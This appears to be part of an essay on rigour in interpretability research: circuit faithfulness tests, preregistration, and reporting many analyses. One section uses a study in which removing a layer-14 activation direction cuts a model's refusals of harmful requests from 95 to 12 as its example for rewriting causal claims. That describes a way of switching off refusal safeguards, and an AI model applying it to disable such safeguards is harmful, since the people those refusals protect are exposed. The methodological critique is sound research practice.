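The compiled circuits show that the tests can recognise a correct circuit in an ideal case. The other failures are harder to interpret, because researchers may have drawn those circuits wrongly or trained networks may not contain circuits with such clean boundaries. GPT-2 small, for instance, has several backup components, which a compiled program doesn't need. Networks trained to follow known rules, like those that Makou and colleagues used to check their tests, are closer to ordinary trained networks, but researchers then have to confirm by experiment how the network follows the rules.

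Passing these tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the circuit counts as ideal until the data show otherwise, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a bad circuit. The equivalence test also doesn't account for how far the circuit's scores are from the model's. A circuit that scored 5 points above the model on half of the prompts and 5 points below it on the other half would pass.

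They also compared the four circuits with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so their performance was not due to chance. Yet the indirect-object circuit could lose about 20% of its connections, and the greater-than circuit about 50%, without becoming less faithful.

Removing either of these two circuits by replacing its activations with values from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing every activation in the model. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

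### Plans made in advance, and every reasonable analysis

Such tests provide much weaker evidence if researchers can choose among them after seeing the results. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before running the study. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests it could help interpretability research too.

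Preregistration may be harder to enforce for neural networks than for clinical trials, which take years, because a researcher can often patch a model in minutes, look at the result and then register the plan. A registered plan is more convincing if it concerns something the researcher could not have examined yet, such as prompts that somebody else will write or an unreleased model.

When several analyses are reasonable, researchers can also run all of them and report how many support the conclusion, as Mahale did for circuits. They should first separate analyses that test different questions, such as ablations with zeros and ablations with values from other prompts. If half of the analyses use one kind of ablation and half use the other, an even split between two conclusions may mean that each is right for one kind.

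Neither practice can expose a mistake that every analysis shares. For example, if all the prompts mention exactly two names, changing the metric or seed will not show what the circuit does with three.

### Rewriting a claim about refusal

Suppose a study of a language model reaches this conclusion:

> The model decides whether to refuse a request by means of a single direction in layer 14.

The researchers averaged the layer's activations over 200 harmful requests, subtracted the average over 200 harmless ones, and used the difference as the direction. Removing it from the activations cut refusals on 100 new harmful requests from 95 to 12. Adding it raised refusals on 100 new harmless requests from 2 to 91. None of 20 random directions of the same length produced more than 6 refusals when added, which gives a p-value of 0.048.

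This is good evidence that the direction can control refusal on requests like these. The conclusion needs more than that:

1. The model has no other route to refusal.
2. The direction carries the decision to refuse, and not an earlier judgement that the request is harmful. The model refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones, so the data can't separate the two.
3. Changing the direction does not activate a dormant pathway or damage the model more generally.
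4. The researchers counted refusals correctly. A garbled answer is not a refusal, but it isn't compliance either.
5. The requests represent those that the claim is about.

The main rival explanation is that the direction represents harmfulness. Models also refuse for other reasons, so researchers can test this by instructing the model to answer only questions about cooking, then asking it 100 harmless questions about history with the direction removed. The model should start answering if all its refusals depend on this direction, and keep refusing if the direction represents only harmfulness.

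Suppose it refuses 97 of the history questions normally and 94 with the direction removed. The original conclusion is then false, and the researchers could write this instead:

> Removing one direction from layer 14 cut this model's refusals of harmful requests from 95 to 12 out of 100, and adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 2 to 91 out of 100. Not every refusal depends on this direction, since removing it barely affected refusals of off-topic questions. The direction may represent whether a request is harmful, but we have not ruled out other differences between our two sets of requests, and other directions may have similar effects. If removing it also garbles some answers, the fall in refusals overstates how often the model would comply.

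If refusals of the history questions had instead fallen to 8, the original conclusion would have passed a serious test. It would still have depended on the other assumptions, and the researchers would still have had to check whether a different direction has the same effect.

### Costs, exploration and empty disclosure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that these practices need not take much compute, because researchers can rotate activations or reset one block without retraining the model, and can reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty. This argument is convincing for probes but less so for sparse autoencoders, because each null model needs a newly trained autoencoder. A researcher without the compute for this can still name the null model she would have used and limit her claim accordingly.

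The workflow exempts exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses and does not test them. Many good ideas begin with an odd pattern, and requiring a list of assumptions at that stage would slow the work for little benefit. The exemption should end when a researcher makes a claim based on the pattern. A researcher who found a direction by scanning every layer can report it as a lead, but needs new prompts to test it.

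The workflow also exempts studies of whether explanations help people. These studies need experiments with human participants, which Leavitt and Morcos say researchers often neglect. They cite one study in which saliency maps did not help participants predict what a network would do, and another in which they helped only slightly.

To the objection that authors will fill the required section with stock phrases, Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. That may be difficult, since the two people in their audit often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions. Authors could also avoid the requirement by choosing softer words, because it applies only to causal claims. Lin and Liu rule out abstracts that could be read either way, but the dispute over whether "encodes" is causal shows that authors would still have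 considerable leeway in their wording.

Reviewers could ask which result would have made the authors weaken their claim. A paper can answer this by stating, "If the behaviour survives when we remove the circuit, we will claim only that the circuit is sufficient." Readers can then check whether the authors kept to it. Stating only "We assume that the circuit is complete" does not answer the question.
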